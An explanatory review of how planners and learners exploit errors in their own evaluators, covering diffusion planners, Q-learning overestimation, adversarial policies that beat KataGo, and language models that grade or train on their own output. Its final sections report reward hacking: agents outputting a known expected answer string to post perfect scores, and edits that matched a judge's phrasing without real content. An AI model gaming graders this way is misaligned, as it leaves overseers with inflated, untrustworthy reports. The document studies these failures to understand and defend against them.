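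*Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses classifier-free guidance to generate intermediate goals, with the final goal as the label. Zhang and colleagues argue that value estimates become too noisy when the final goal is far away. In their simplified model, the agent is on a line and the error in each estimate grows with the distance to the goal. If the typical error is half that distance, a planner that compares values picks an intermediate goal in the wrong direction about 10% of the time when the final goal is twice as far away as the intermediate goal, and 39% of the time when it is ten times as far. A generator doesn't compare values, but it can still pick the wrong direction, and Zhang and colleagues note that this may happen more often on longer tasks or when the data are sparse.

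### Good plans that the data lack

A planner that stays near its training data can still produce plans that aren't in that data. If one recording goes from A to B and another from B to C, Diffuser can join them into a route from A to C. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025) extends this by generating many short segments that fit together into plans much longer than any in the training data.

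*State-Covering Trajectory Stitching for Diffusion Planners* (2025) reports that even though diffusion planners can join segments, they have trouble making coherent plans much longer than their training examples and often can't handle kinds of route missing from the data. Adding artificially joined trajectories to the training data helped a two-level planner with unfamiliar tasks. This widens the data's coverage, but the planner would also learn to treat any faulty join in the new data as familiar.

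*Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (Jeon, Min and Park, 2025) tested how well a planner can leave its usual routes. An agent in a maze had to pick up a piece of gold before going to its goal, and the gold lay off the shortest path. The network had learned ordinary routes between two points, and the only guidance was a score based on the distance to the gold.

| Method | Single-task mazes | Multi-task mazes |
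|---|---|---|
| Diffuser with guidance | 6.8 | 8.8 |
| Several plans, keeping the best | 21.1 | 44.9 |
| Tree-guided planner | 43.7 | 72.4 |

The tree-guided planner first generates a varied set of plans by pushing them apart. It then cuts each plan at a random point, adds some noise to the rest and denoises it with guidance towards the gold. Each guided search therefore starts from a plan that is already close to the data. This second stage accounts for most of the gain, because without it the scores were only 24.7 and 47.2.

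With plain guidance, the best strength depended on how far the gold was from the network's preferred route. Weak guidance leaves the agent on that route, while strong guidance can produce a plan that no longer makes sense. So a designer can't set the strength correctly in advance without knowing how unusual the best plan is.

Lee and Choi had the same problem when they steered Diffuser towards rare routes. Diffuser found shortcuts it had been missing, but it also produced more routes through walls. Adding LoMAP removed many of the impossible routes and kept some of the shortcuts, although they show this only with pictures of sampled plans.

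The rail yard example shows the drawback of relying on coverage. Suppose the city opens a footpath across the yard, so that the score of 9.5 is now correct. The learned prior still favors the street by 1,000 to 1, and at T = 1 the robot takes the better route only once in 224 plans. Lowering T to 0.1 would make it use the footpath almost every time, but would also make it drive into the fence if there were no footpath. Because the prior measures only how familiar a plan is, it penalizes good and bad new plans equally when they have the same score.

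How much this reduces performance depends on the data. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, sampling without guidance and keeping the best plan worked best in the mazes, where many of the recordings were close to optimal. Classifier-free guidance did slightly better in a simulated kitchen, where most of the recordings were poor. They suggest that the quality of the recordings explains the difference. If so, keeping plans within what the data cover reduces performance little when the data already contain excellent plans, and most when the agent is supposed to improve on everything it was trained on.

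### Proposals that learn from the scores

GTP tries to avoid this price by retraining its diffusion model on its own highest-scoring plans. In an idealized version, each round of training multiplies the probability of a plan by exp(J/λ), where λ is a temperature. After n rounds, the probability is proportional to

p₀(τ) × exp(nJ(τ)/λ)

where p₀ is the original prior. This has the same effect as lowering T to λ/n. With λ = 1, the robot's prior would favor the street for four rounds and the yard from the fifth, and after ten rounds it would favor the yard by about 3,300 to 1.

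*Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* proves that if the scores stay fixed, the proposals eventually concentrate on the plans with the highest scores, provided the original prior gave such plans some chance. The theorem applies equally to deserved and inflated scores. But GTP keeps retraining its models on real attempts, as DreamerV3 does, so its scores change, which can protect it from inflated ones.

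When GTP acts, it scores each plan by the most optimistic of its several dynamics models, so that it tries even plans that only one model rates highly. When it trains its value function and its proposals, it uses the median prediction instead. On the two-legged walker, using the median for acting as well lowered the best average return only from 5,546 to 5,238, while using a single dynamics model lowered it to 1,998.

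When GTP was retrained only on its own samples, its proposals collapsed onto a narrow set of plans and the return fell to 1,652. Adding random variations of the best plans raised the return to 4,599. The full version did best by moving those plans in the direction that raised their predicted score. This is the kind of step that pushes a guided plan away from its data.

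## Game-playing networks that both choose and value moves

Diffuser uses one network to propose plans and another to score them. Q-learning, a long-established method of learning by trial and error, uses a single set of estimates for both jobs. Each estimate, written Q(s, a), is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s. When the agent has acted, received a reward r and reached a new situation s′, it moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards

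r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where γ is the discount factor and the maximum is over all the actions a′ available next. The same estimates therefore pick the best next action and supply its value.

This exposes Q-learning to the optimizer's curse. If ten actions are all worth 0 and the errors in their estimated values have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.54, as it does for ten equal plans. A second set of estimates with independent errors would value the chosen action at 0 on average, because its errors didn't affect the choice.

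### Double Q-learning

In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt (2010) tested Q-learning on roulette. The player could place any of 170 different $1 bets or walk away, which paid $0. Almost every bet loses about five cents on average, so walking away is best. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning's estimated value for every bet was between $22.63 and $22.67, so a player who followed these estimates would never walk away.

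By then the estimates for different bets were only four cents apart, so picking the highest added almost nothing to the error. Most of the inflation must have come from earlier in training, when each estimate depended on a few spins and the highest of 170 could be far too high. That value then went into the update for every bet. By the end, the updates were pulling the estimates down towards about $21.50 (95% of $22.67, minus the average loss), but each update moved an estimate only a hundred-thousandth of the way there. With a schedule that let the estimates change faster, they came to about $9.60.

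Van Hasselt's solution, double Q-learning, keeps two tables of estimates, A and B, and uses each experience to update only one of them. To update A, the agent picks the best next action according to A but uses B's estimate of that action's value. To update B, it does the reverse. On roulette, double Q-learning approached the right values much faster than ordinary Q-learning.

The second table, B, corrects the estimated value of the chosen action, but A can still choose the wrong one. Suppose two actions are worth 0 and 1, and every estimate again has an error with a standard deviation of 1. A chooses the worse action 24% of the time. A's estimates for the actions it chooses average 1.20, while B's average 0.76, which is the true average value of those actions. Since the better action is worth 1, double Q-learning can underestimate how well the agent could do.

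B's errors also have to be independent of A's. Otherwise B may confirm A's mistakes, as the models in an ensemble can.

### Overestimates in Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), van Hasselt, Guez and Silver of Google DeepMind measured this bias in DQN, a version of Q-learning that replaces the table with a deep neural network. They compared DQN's estimates with the rewards it went on to receive in 49 Atari games and found that it overestimated in all of them. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the estimates became far too high. In Pong, DQN overestimated slightly but still played optimally.

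The games had no randomness, so the errors came from the network's imperfect learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that errors from any source can lead to overestimation. Suppose m actions are equally good, and the estimates are right on average across the actions but have a mean squared error of C. Then the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), even if the errors depend on each other. With ten actions and C = 1, that is a third of a point.

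The remedy, Double DQN, takes its second set of estimates from an older copy of the network, which DQN already kept to make training more stable. The median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5 to 114.7, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100.

An older copy of a network is not an independent evaluator, however. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated action values in 56 of 57 Atari games. They trained two sets of estimates on different samples of the agent's experience and varied how much of the network the two sets shared.

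| What the two sets of estimates share | Overestimation | Overall score compared with Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| The whole network, in an older copy (Double DQN) | In 56 of 57 games | – |
| All layers except the last | Less than Double DQN in 42 of 57 games | 31% higher |
| Only the layers that process the image | Lower still, often an underestimate | 32% higher |
| Nothing | Lowest, often an underestimate | 23% higher |

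This is unusually direct evidence about sharing, because Nagarajan and colleagues varied how much the estimates shared and kept most of the method the same. Less sharing reduced overestimation, but the agent with two separate networks scored lower than the agents that shared some layers. Storing the two sets' experience separately, so that no experience trained both, reduced overestimation further, but with separate networks it also lowered the score substantially. Shared layers presumably learn more from the same amount of experience, which can matter more than an accurate estimate.

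Many current actor-critic methods, including TD3 and Soft Actor-Critic, use clipped double Q-learning, which trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. If the critics' errors were independent and had a standard deviation of 1, the lower estimate of an action would be 0.56 too low on average, which offsets the tendency to pick overrated actions. But both critics learn from the same experiences and towards the same target, so they may well share their larger mistakes. Other methods use more than two critics.

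Q-learning doesn't meet the coverage premise, because it takes the maximum over all actions, including those the agent has hardly tried. These results therefore concern sharing alone, which gives no protection. When an estimate is too high, Q-learning chooses the action because of that error and then uses the same estimate as the action's value. Comparing the estimate with itself can't reveal the mistake, so the correction has to come from a separate estimate or from what happens when the agent acts.

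### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo is the strongest freely available Go program. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how it learned by playing against itself, using a method based on DeepMind's AlphaZero.

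KataGo has one neural network with two main outputs. The policy head gives each possible move a probability, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Monte Carlo tree search combines them. On each pass, called a visit, the search follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position it hasn't examined, then asks the network to evaluate it. In the standard form of the algorithm, the search follows the move with the highest value of

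average value + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where the average is over the positions the search has already reached through that move, P is the policy head's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the position so far, n is the number that tried this move, and c is a constant. After the same number of visits, a move with a probability of 50% gets a bonus 500 times as large as one with a probability of 0.1%. The search therefore spends little time on moves that the policy head considers unlikely, unless they turn out to have high values.

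In training, the policy head learns to predict the moves that these searches favor, and the value head learns to predict who wins the game. The planner and the evaluator share most of a network and learn from the same games, much like the arrangement Charles Foster defended. The search is still an algorithm outside the network, and it can compare thousands or millions of positions, so selection pressure isn't weak.

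KataGo doesn't need a learned model of how moves change the board, because its search applies the rules of Go exactly. Its errors are in the value head, but they resemble world-model errors more than errors about what to value, because the value head predicts a fact, who will win. If it estimates a 99% chance of winning and KataGo loses, the loss is evidence against that estimate.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

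Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, for the sole purpose of beating KataGo. The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones, and learned from its own moves. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could see the network's output for any position, but they didn't use its weights.

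The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing was safe. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version, so the researchers trained a new adversary.

The second adversary got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captured all of it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. The table shows how often this adversary beat KataGo without the passing rule.

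| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The difference between the last two rows could be chance, but more search clearly helped. It helps partly because a large enough tree can reach the capture, where the rules determine the outcome that the value head had misjudged. The adversary used only 600 visits per move.

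The adversary lost at Go even to amateurs. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

People could learn the strategy too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games, then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server without help from a computer. The same player also won after giving the program nine handicap stones (extra stones placed on the board before play). A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Others later used similar attacks against several more leading Go programs.

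### Why KataGo's own search left the error in place

KataGo had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the error before.

Self-play corrects the value head when the result of a game contradicts its estimate. With a ring, that happens only if one copy of KataGo captures it. If the network rates the ring as safe, neither copy is likely to attack or defend it, so it usually survives and the result appears to confirm the estimate. Wang and colleagues point out that self-play will already have found the easily discovered exploits, and training will have removed them. The remaining errors are ones that two copies of the same player are unlikely to expose.

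This looks like the cancellation of errors that Foster's argument predicts. KataGo's planner rarely produced the attack that its evaluator would have misjudged, because both had learned from games without that attack. KataGo also became stronger with more search in ordinary games, which is evidence against the reply that a capable internal search puts the same pressure on the evaluator as an outside adversary. Its search examined huge numbers of positions without turning the evaluator's error into a weakness that ordinary opponents could use.

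However, Go is a favorable case. Each game ends with a real result, so the evaluator gets regular corrections. The score is also a chance of winning, which can't exceed 100%, so a misjudged ring can't look better than a certain win. A player who is already far ahead therefore gains little by aiming for one. DaemonicSigil's counterfeit diamonds scored 50 times as high as real ones, which gives a planner a much stronger reason to choose them.

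The losses also show that sharing a network did not keep KataGo from making adversarial plans. The adversary could only place stones and pass, so KataGo itself chose every move that built the ring. Its search used the same network to suggest replies and to judge them, so even millions of visits often failed to reveal the danger in time.

An outside adversary can also undermine coverage by changing which situations the planner faces. Suppose a rival courier knows that the delivery robot treats the fenced rail yard as open ground, and parks vans across the streets the robot normally uses. Until now, the robot's usual routes have kept it from proposing to cross the yard. With those streets blocked, the yard may be the best route it can find.

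So KataGo supports only a limited form of the claim about an agent's own planning. Self-play kept the program from exploiting its blind spot much, and for the same reason left the blind spot for others to exploit. An agent that works alone may never be harmed by such an error, but one that meets competitors, fraudsters or other learning programs could be.

### Attempts to repair the blind spot

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary's win rate fell steadily, and by May 2023 the adversary lost all 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits per move.

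Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was this same training on ring positions, which KataGo's developers had continued and expanded. For the second, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might prevent KataGo from judging large rings correctly.

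All three programs still lost many games to adversaries trained against them, even with 65,536 visits per move.

| Defence | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

After the repeated contest, the final version of the program lost only a few percent of games to adversaries it had already met. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary that hadn't taken part in the contest, using less than 5% of the computation used for the defended program. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The defence made new attacks require more computation but didn't prevent them.

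The transformer's failure suggests that convolutional networks aren't the cause. At 512 visits, the transformer even lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never played against it. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program has little incentive to explore when its opponent has the same strength and reasoning. They didn't test that explanation directly, and a larger transformer or another design might do better.

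The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asks whether KataGo has one or two bugs that more training could fix, or so many misjudgments that someone can always train a new adversary. The later attacks partly support both possibilities. Most of them used another version of the ring, which a human player can easily handle once someone explains the idea. The network seems to have learned particular rings but not the general rule.

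But one adversary exploited an unrelated weakness. In this "gift attack," KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The adversary won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it did worse when KataGo searched more. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR AI, where several of the researchers worked, reports that a ring attack on the same network won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

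A commenter on the forum version of *Beyond the Board* suggested that the newer attacks delay the collapse so that it is too many moves ahead for the network to detect. That would be consistent with extra search helping, but it wouldn't explain why the network fails to learn a general rule about rings.

Defending against a known attack took little computation, so Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. The obstacle is finding those attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as the defensive training in their repeated contest. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while an attacker is trying to exploit it. Continued learning would remove an advantage that all these adversaries had, unlimited practice against a program that couldn't change.

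### Go programs since 2024

These win rates may not apply to today's KataGo. The newest network Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and news items on the KataGo training site show that public training continued in 2025. More training on known attacks should make those attacks less effective, but the earlier repairs failed only against newly trained adversaries. A current network's results against old adversaries would therefore be weak evidence of whether the blind spot is gone.

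Research on other games suggests that the weakness of self-play isn't limited to Go. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested agents trained by self-play on poker and other small games against an adversary that could remove some of their actions. Choosing which actions to remove did more damage than removing them at random. In one family of poker games, this advantage grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. Further training didn't help the agents recover. But this adversary changes the rules, whereas KataGo's opponents won with legal moves.

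A top human player has also beaten KataGo without using a known trick. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea won a three-game match 2–1 with a two-stone handicap (technews, 2026, *シン・ジンソがKataGoに勝った夜、人間の囲碁はまだ終わっていないのか*). Shin lost the first game after imitating the program's style of play. In the last game, Shin secured territory, avoided large fights early and won by 11.5 points. Using the ring attack, a much weaker player had given an earlier KataGo nine stones and still won.

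## Language models that grade their own output

KataGo becomes a planner when a tree search uses its network. A language model doesn't need a separate search program, because one network can write an answer and then, with a different prompt, grade it. The model is the planner while it writes and the evaluator while it grades.

In DragonGod's 2023 thread, one participant cited ChatGPT as evidence that an AI system can be safe without withstanding every possible input. Many prompts made ChatGPT misbehave, but it didn't steer itself towards them, so people who weren't trying to break it rarely had trouble. The participant added that language models could seldom influence their own future inputs. DaemonicSigil also treated language models as a special case, because they had no planning module.

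The remark fits a chatbot that answers a question once and has no score to raise, but less so now that developers let models use their own grades. In self-refinement, the model's weights stay fixed and it uses its grades to revise its work, with each version becoming part of the next input. In self-training, the grades serve as rewards, and training changes the weights to earn more reward. Both methods have led models to produce work that they grade highly but that people or tests do not.

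### Revising work for a higher grade

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model play both the author and the judge of an essay. They started from 23 human-written college application essays. The judge graded each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, gave it an overall grade and suggested changes. The author then rewrote the essay, and the two repeated this for five rounds. Human graders used the same rubric and saw each version without its history.

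With GPT-3.5 as both editor and judge, the judge and the human graders roughly agreed about the original essays. After the edits, the judge's grades were much higher than the human ones. In the last round the human grades fell, while the judge's stayed high. Grammar was the only item on which both sets of grades kept rising. GPT-4 also overrated its edited essays, but by less, and the human grades for its later versions were rising.

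The loop kept every new version rather than choosing among several candidates, so the pressure towards a high grade came from the judge's advice about what would earn one.

Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see. When both saw the same number, GPT-3.5's grades drifted away from the human ones, and further with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the difference from the human grades was no longer statistically significant, though 23 essays per setting may be too few to detect a real one. In a more convincing check, the same model saw a single essay with no history and gave grades close to the human ones. So GPT-3.5 could grade these essays reasonably well, but graded them badly as part of the conversation that had produced them. Pan and colleagues suspect that the shared history led the author and the judge to misread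 the rubric in the same way.

Those models are old, but a newer experiment found a larger effect even though the model didn't revise its output. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and pick one by its own judgment (best-of-N selection), then used hidden tests to check whether the chosen program worked. With one program to choose from, the share of programs the model accepted was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests. With 16, the gap was 59 points, and the share that passed had risen only from 27% to 29%.

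The model wrote every candidate itself, so coverage was nearly as good as possible. But it accepted about 45% of its wrong programs, so even a small set of candidates was likely to include a wrong one that it would accept.

### Do models prefer their own writing?

If a judge overrates its own writing, the assumption that it is accurate fails for the plans a self-grading planner proposes. Such overrating is hard to measure, since a good model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

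*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared answers of about equal quality. Two other models graded the answers out of ten, and a pair counted as equal if their average grades were within a quarter of a point of each other. The study also corrected for each judge's general tastes, using pairs that didn't include its own answers. Of the 20 models tested, several of the most advanced could tell good answers from bad ones but still clearly favored their own text. More capable models weren't reliably fairer. These results depend on the two graders correctly identifying equal answers, and their grades agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.66).

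Studies that use other standards also find the bias. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares judges with human labels and with unrelated judges, and reports that in most pairs the judge shows an excess preference for text from its own model or model family. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also found self-preference in models trained to reason at length, sometimes at least as much as in other models.

A judge can also overrate its own text because it favors machine-written text in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and descriptions written by the same five models. The models' extra preference for their own writing averaged 1.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Their shared preference for model-written text was far larger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions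 over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time.

Żatuchin also describes earlier research in which judges gave higher grades to text they found predictable, whoever wrote it. This is a problem for the premise of coverage, because a wrong answer in the model's usual style would score higher than it should simply for being familiar.

Self-preference is harder to remove when the text states a belief. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) studied judges that preferred their own wrong answers to another model's right ones. Rewording the answers made this less common, but a judge could still recognize its own answer by the opinion it expressed. Removing the preference completely would mean separating a judge's verdicts from what it believes is correct.

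### Training on the model's own votes

Reinforcement learning on mathematics normally needs correct answers to check a model's solutions against. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the model's most common answer instead. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and training rewarded every solution whose final answer matched the most common one.

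On two sets of problems, this worked about as well as training on the correct answers. The model's best accuracy on separate competition problems was roughly double its accuracy before training. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy rose just as fast at first, peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. By step 1,200, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text and a final answer of 1.

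Since all the solutions now agreed, the model was earning almost the highest possible reward. The answer it had collapsed to was an adversarial plan, nothing like the solutions it had started with. The model's distance from its original version jumped just as accuracy fell, so training had destroyed its initial coverage.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested five rewards that a model can compute from its own output. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains models on problems with checkable answers.) All five raised accuracy and then lowered it. Tuning the settings delayed the decline, but even the most stable version collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

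The reward affected how the model collapsed. One reward was the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its words. Every extra word makes the product smaller, so the answers became very short. Two other rewards were higher when average uncertainty was lower, and the model began to repeat itself because repeated text is easy to predict.

The early gains aren't guaranteed either. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), voting helped only models that specialized in mathematics. A general model improved on science questions for a while, then converged on a single output after 500 steps.

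He and colleagues explain the early gains as mostly the result of training making a model more confident in the answers it already tends to give. They trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, its usual answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. This helps overall when the model's usual answers are mostly right. It can help even when they are wrong, because training on a problem the model kept getting wrong sometimes corrected its answer to a different problem.

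### Pressure from training

With the same number of training steps, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 128 problems or fewer and consistent collapse with 512 or more. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) offers an explanation that also shows how a model can come to exploit its evaluator without planning to.

Suppose there are N problems, each with two possible answers, A and B. Let zᵢ be the model's leaning on problem i, measured as the logarithm of the odds of A over B. In Ding's model,

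zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ affects only that problem, v affects all of them, and λ is the strength of the shared effect. In a real network, v could be a general habit of answering 1. Let F(z) be the average push that one round of voting gives to a problem with leaning z. It points towards whichever answer is already ahead. Each training step then changes zᵢ in proportion to

F(zᵢ)/N + λ²⟨F⟩

where ⟨F⟩ is the average push over all the problems. The first part shrinks as N grows, because training divides its attention among more problems. The second doesn't, because every problem pushes on the shared habit.

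If half the problems lean towards A and half towards B, the pushes on v cancel. But training is noisy, and sooner or later v tilts slightly towards one answer, say A. That makes A win a few more votes, the votes reward A, and v tilts further. With three votes per problem, the tilt keeps growing while the model gives its preferred answers a probability below about 79%. Above that, the individual problems are settled enough to resist it. Adding problems makes each one settle more slowly, which gives the tilt more time. Collapse becomes likely beyond roughly

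N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

problems, where δ is the size of the first accidental tilt and G is larger when the model starts out less confident.

In Ding's simulations, the change came when λ²NG reached about 2.6. If the model initially assigns a probability of 62% to its preferred answers, G is about 0.51. The limit is then about 500 problems for λ = 0.1 and about 130 for λ = 0.2.

Ding also trained a small language-model-style network on its own votes. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory is less useful for forecasting because calculations from the untrained network underestimated how often collapse would happen. A bonus for varied answers stopped the drift towards one answer, but the instability moved to another direction that the problems shared.

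Gradient descent makes the changes that earn reward, and a small change that shifts the model's answers to every problem towards the same answer earns it on many problems at once. The model can therefore learn this loophole without working out that unanimous votes earn high reward. Charles Foster argued that an agent needs some cause to think of a loophole, but that requirement doesn't apply here, because each small step is rewarded before anything resembling a strategy exists.

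This pressure differs from the pressure from planning. A planning agent might decline to run a wide search because it expects the search to turn up something bad, as Alex Turner hoped. But a model that sincerely tries to solve every problem still gets the update that follows from its votes, and that update changes the same weights that store its good intentions.

Training a model on its own votes also changes the evaluator, so it can create new errors, whereas the delivery robot's planner could only exploit errors already in its world model. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that the accuracy of the voted labels fell steadily before the model's performance dropped sharply. Leaving out the wrong labels kept training stable, but this requires knowing the correct answers.

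Shafayat and colleagues found a simpler remedy. They had the original model vote on every problem once, before training, and used the resulting labels throughout. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was about as good. Using only the easiest third of the problems also prevented collapse for as long as they trained, and they could determine when to stop using a small set of problems with known answers.

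### The same judge or a separate one

Zhou trained models on verdicts reached by reading an answer and deciding whether it is right, which voting doesn't involve. Zhou also tested the effect of using someone else's model as the judge.

Zhou had Qwen3-4B write four answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems and judge them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou then trained the model to make accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. After two rounds, the share of answers the model accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, while its true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Accuracy was low because the required answer format suppressed the model's reasoning. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the acceptance rate hardly changed relative to accuracy, so self-judging caused the inflation.

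The participant who made the remark about ChatGPT also imagined a 30,000-word book that a genie had perfected to convince readers that the book solved AI alignment, and asked whether the book would contain a solution. Zhou's training produced wrong answers of this kind on a small scale, and the table shows that they also convinced other judges.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
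|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the writer itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B (same family, larger) | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

The writer had trained only against itself, so it can't have learned quirks specific to Llama or Gemma. The judges must share weaknesses, as Żatuchin's results on taste would suggest.

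Zhou also trained the Qwen model against the Llama judge from the start. The acceptance rate ended up 40 percentage points above the true accuracy. Self-judging had left gaps of 53 to 64 points on the same test questions, depending on the size of the model. The separate judge helped, though perhaps only because Llama was stricter to begin with. When training required judges from all three families to accept an answer, the share of wrong answers that got past all three rose from 41% to 73%. A fourth judge that had played no part in the training also accepted more wrong answers.

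The damage depends on how often the writer is wrong. Let a be its accuracy, f the share of its wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of its right answers that the judge rejects. Then

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a)f − am

which can't be more than 1 − a. At an accuracy of 20%, the gap can reach 80 points, and Zhou measured 74. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy was 84% and the gap only 9 points. A model can therefore grade itself fairly safely on problems it nearly always solves, but those are the problems where it has least to learn. Even at low accuracy the outcome varied. With Gemma as both writer and judge, the inflation appeared in three of five training runs.

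Changing the order in which the judge worked helped most. When Zhou's prompt asked the judge to recompute the answer and reject it if unsure, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, it accepted 1.2%. The judge could see the writer's answer both times.

So the model could solve these problems, but seeing a finished answer biased its calculation towards that answer. DaemonicSigil argued that a value function may ignore information it receives. This happened here inside a single network, which had the knowledge to reject the answers but mostly didn't use it.

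When Zhou used the judge's independent answer as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. But accuracy didn't improve, and the method needs a judge that can solve the problem. In this experiment the judge solved 93% of the problems by itself, far more than the writer did in its restricted format. On the programming problems, writing its own solution first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's overestimate from 38 points to 23. Doing the same raised the smallest judge's overestimate from 59 points to 64, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

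The labels that Shafayat and colleagues fixed in advance probably work for the same reason, since nothing the writer produces can change them. Freezing the judge isn't enough, because it still reads the answer and can be misled by it. Zhou kept an unchanged copy of the original 4-billion-parameter judge, and training still raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 65% to 89%.

### Planning around the grader

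In these experiments, a revision loop, a selection rule or gradient descent supplied the optimization pressure, so the model didn't have to think about its grader. More capable agents sometimes do think about it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents in self-improvement loops that aimed at the score itself. One agent mentioned the expected answer in its recorded reasoning and wrote that it would output that exact string. The runs that exploited the test this way reported 47 correct out of 47, but the same skill scored 68% in a clean environment without tools. Across six sets of tests, the exploited runs all reported 100%, while clean runs scored between 35% and 89%. Another loop raised its score without breaking any rule, through an edit that matched the judge's phrasing but had no real content.

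The remark about ChatGPT doesn't describe agents like these, which looked for ways around a test even though no user was trying to break them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how it was scored. The grader in that evaluation was external, though, not the agents' own judgment. Turner's point that an agent rewarded for high scores will readily think of studying its evaluator could explain both cases, but it doesn't imply that an agent would plan to fool its own judgment.
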